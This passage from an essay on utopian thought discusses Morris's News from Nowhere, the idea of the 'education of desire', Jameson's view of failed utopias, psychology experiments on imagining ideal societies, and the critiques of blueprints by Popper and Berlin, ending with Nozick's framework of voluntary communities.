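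Levitas thinks Morris's society is simpler than any that could really exist, but you can agree with her and still learn from the scene. If you decide that nobody would row strangers across the river in January without wages, you now have a reason for wages, where before you may have taken them for granted. You can also see that the reason applies better to some jobs than to others.

### The education of desire

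The French philosopher Miguel Abensour called this use of utopia "the education of desire". According to *Arguments within English Marxism*, he thought Morris had broken with a tradition of drawing up models of future societies. In Abensour's view, Morris wanted to make readers long for a better life and question their present values, which didn't require a precise plan. The historian E. P. Thompson welcomed this reading.

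Morris was replying to Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, in which citizens serve in an "industrial army" and retire at 45. In his review, which Levitas quotes, Morris objected to the ideal of minimising labour and wanted instead to reduce the *pain* in labour until it was no longer a pain. Someone who had only wished for shorter hours might read both books and realise they would prefer work worth doing. If they had expected little from work because every job they'd had was dull, Morris would have helped them notice an adaptive preference.

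But an advertisement can also make people want something new that may not be good for them. A reader who now longs to carve furniture could try it for a few months and see whether the longing lasts.

*Politics, Ideology and Utopia* (2011) argues that this way of thinking about utopia leaves out the essential idea of a good place. If a utopia only has to stir our desires, it hardly matters whether anyone would be better off living there. Morris seems to have cared about that. His book ends with the hope that, if others can see what he has seen, "it may be called a vision rather than a dream".

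### What a failed utopia can reveal

The critic Fredric Jameson finds utopias useful even when they fail. According to boundary 2, he distinguishes utopia as an impulse from utopia as a programme. The Nation's *Utopia and Dystopia Are Twins* says that he treats utopias as tools for diagnosing what is wrong with a society. Two utopias that could never exist together can therefore support the same criticism. For example, a utopia that guarantees everybody a job and one that abolishes jobs both draw attention to people whose lives are miserable because they depend on finding work.

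In *Archaeologies of the Future* (2005), Jameson goes further and argues that the best utopias are those that fail most completely, because an author who tries and fails to imagine a radically different society shows us the limits of what people at the time could imagine.

*News from Nowhere* may contain such a failure. Morris abolishes money, prisons and Parliament, but women still serve the breakfast, and an old man explains that a clever woman takes great pleasure in managing a house. People at the time could imagine an alternative. Bellamy, in the book Morris was answering, had already described public kitchens and laundries that freed women from housework. The failure was therefore Morris's own, or perhaps he liked the arrangement. To show that a whole period couldn't imagine something, Jameson would need to find the same gap in many of its utopias, including the obscure ones.

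### Testing what utopias do to people

Levitas's *The Concept of Utopia* (2010), first published in 1990, examines what utopias are for as well as what they contain. Psychologists have taken three functions from her work:

- **Compensation:** people escape into a pleasant fantasy.
- **Criticism:** the ideal gives them a standard by which to judge their own society.
- **Change:** it gives them something to work towards.

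In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) tested whether imagining an ideal society leads people to seek change, criticize their own society or escape into fantasy. In one experiment with 201 Americans, some people wrote about their ideal society before answering questions, while others only answered the questions. Those who wrote first were more willing to take action for change, such as volunteering or giving money, by 0.34 standard deviations. They were also less satisfied with their society (by 0.45) and saw its system as less fair (by 0.50). They weren't significantly more interested in escapism.

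Another experiment divided 197 people into five groups. Those who described a utopia, either alone or before describing the present society, were again more critical and more willing to act. Those who described the present first and the utopia second were no different from people who hadn't described a utopia. This result is fragile because each group had only about 40 people. If it holds up, participants weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because both orders gave the same hints about what those answers were.

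Across all their studies, Fernando and colleagues report a larger effect of 0.66 on willingness to act. But this includes surveys, in which people who like thinking about ideal societies may also be more politically active for other reasons. The experiments are better evidence of the effect of imagining a utopia, but they measured only intentions, and people can state an intention without acting on it.

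Two experiments had less consistent results. In *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked some people to imagine a future in which humanity had dealt with climate change. In the first experiment, with 413 Americans, this raised people's intention to act to 4.01 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.63 among those who imagined nothing. In the second, with about 440 people, it had no overall effect. Imagining the good future made people more hopeful, but it apparently also reassured them. They were less afraid, and fear was more closely linked to wanting to act than hope was.

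These participants invented their own futures, which they presumably liked. *Greens or Space Invaders*, by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, instead gave people a short description of a society to imagine, which is closer to reading a utopia. The Green society had clean energy, protected wildlife and "just enough to share". The Sci-Fi society had robots that met almost every need, and wealth for everyone. A comparison group described an ordinary day.

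In the first study, with 124 people, neither utopia significantly increased the desire for change overall. But the more people liked the Green society, the more they wanted change and the more likely they were to give some of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. Liking the Sci-Fi society was not significantly related to either. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales from the second study, which had 288 participants.

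| | Green | Sci-Fi | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to act for the environment | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.35 |
| Strives to improve the environment | 5.00 | 4.69 | 4.46 |
| Strives to improve the economy | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.09 |
| Ordinary people can help bring this society about | 5.12 | 4.43 | not asked |
| Likes the society | 5.54 | 4.25 | not asked |

The Green description raised intentions to act for the environment by about 0.42 standard deviations compared with an ordinary day. Fernando and colleagues think this is partly because people can see how to help. Anyone can join a campaign or use less energy, but few people can invent a robot. The comparison favours the Green society because most of the questions were about the environment. A fairer test would also measure whether people wanted to study engineering or pay for research. The regression results are also hard to interpret,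 because their signs fit the averages only if the team coded the two societies the opposite way from what they reported.

None of this shows that the Green society would be better to live in, since a terrible future might inspire thousands of volunteers and a wonderful one might motivate nobody because it seems remote.

### Popper and Berlin on the danger of blueprints

The philosopher Karl Popper worried about what those volunteers might do. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and the lecture "Utopia and Violence", he criticised politicians who choose an ideal society first and then rebuild everything to match it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

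1. Science can't tell us which ideal society to aim for.
2. People with different ideals therefore can't settle their dispute by reasoning alone.
3. A plan for a whole society takes many years, so its leaders have to stop people from changing the goal.
4. They end up suppressing criticism, including the complaints that would have told them the plan was failing.

Popper preferred to tackle the worst evils one at a time, partly because it is easier to see whether a small reform has worked.

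Isaiah Berlin thought the ideal of a perfect society was incoherent because genuine values conflict. A society can't have both complete liberty and complete equality, or both perfect justice and perfect mercy. He also feared what people would do if they believed in a final solution to all human problems, since almost any sacrifice would seem justified to make everyone happy forever.

Étienne Cabet's experience supports some of this. After writing the utopian novel *Voyage en Icarie*, he settled with his followers in Nauvoo, Illinois, in 1849 to live by its principles. He later issued rules that banned tobacco, required silence in the workshops and forbade complaints about the food. The members expelled him in 1856, which they probably could not have done if he had controlled an army.

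Panayiotou (2020), in *(Im)possible Worlds*, looked for a link between idealism and violence in ordinary people. Among 1,285 Poles, those who agreed with statements such as "We should strive to create an ideal society" were very slightly more willing to justify physical attacks on newcomers (a correlation of 0.09). Two experiments found that imagining an ideal society had no effect on such attitudes. In a third, with 168 people in Canterbury, those who imagined ideal changes were more tolerant of verbal abuse than those who imagined realistic ones, but no more tolerant of physical violence. So imagining a utopia doesn't seem to make most people dangerous. Popper, however, was mainly concerned about leaders who had both a plan and the power to enforce it, and experiments in which people write for a few minutes can't test that concern.

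### Many utopias instead of one

Robert Nozick accepts that no single society could suit everyone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he lists a varied group of people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor, and asks whether one kind of life would be best for all of them. He proposes the framework of voluntary communities that Karnofsky found hard to picture. In this framework, Morris's admirers could live without money and Bellamy's could join an industrial army.

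Nozick allows utopians to practise their ideals and recruit others, but not to force anyone to take part. He thinks this would be a better way to find good societies than designing one in advance. People would try many arrangements and abandon those they disliked, so a bad idea could fail without ruining a whole country. Unlike a novel, these communities would provide observations of people living in them, though with a selection effect, because all the members would be volunteers.

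The framework has its own problems. Leaving is easy only if you have money and somewhere to go, and children don't choose the community they grow up in. Some ideals also can't be confined to one community. A village that gives up fossil fuels will still suffer from everyone else's emissions, and people who think eating animals is a terrible wrong won't be satisfied if only their own village stops.

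### Criticism without a final plan

Popper's objection applies to imposing a utopia, but readers can use one to criticise the present without wanting to impose it. Utopian fiction may even help Popper's own project of tackling the worst evils one at a time, because somebody first has to notice those evils, including the ones everybody has got used to. People also seem to agree about evils more easily than about ideals. In Karnofsky's survey, for example, respondents rated the end of hunger or violence above any complete utopia.

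A critic eventually needs some alternative, though not a perfect one. Morris can persuade readers that dull work does serious harm, but if nobody can get the sewers cleaned without it, it may still be worth doing. To show that we should change things, a critic would have to find a particular improvement, such as a machine or a fairer rota, and try it.

A reader drawn to Morris's England has learned something about what they want, and perhaps about what their own life lacks. But they may only want relief, like Orwell's man with toothache, so their longing is at most indirect evidence about which distant future would be best. It does give them a good question to ask about any proposed society: what would people there do all day, and would they enjoy it?
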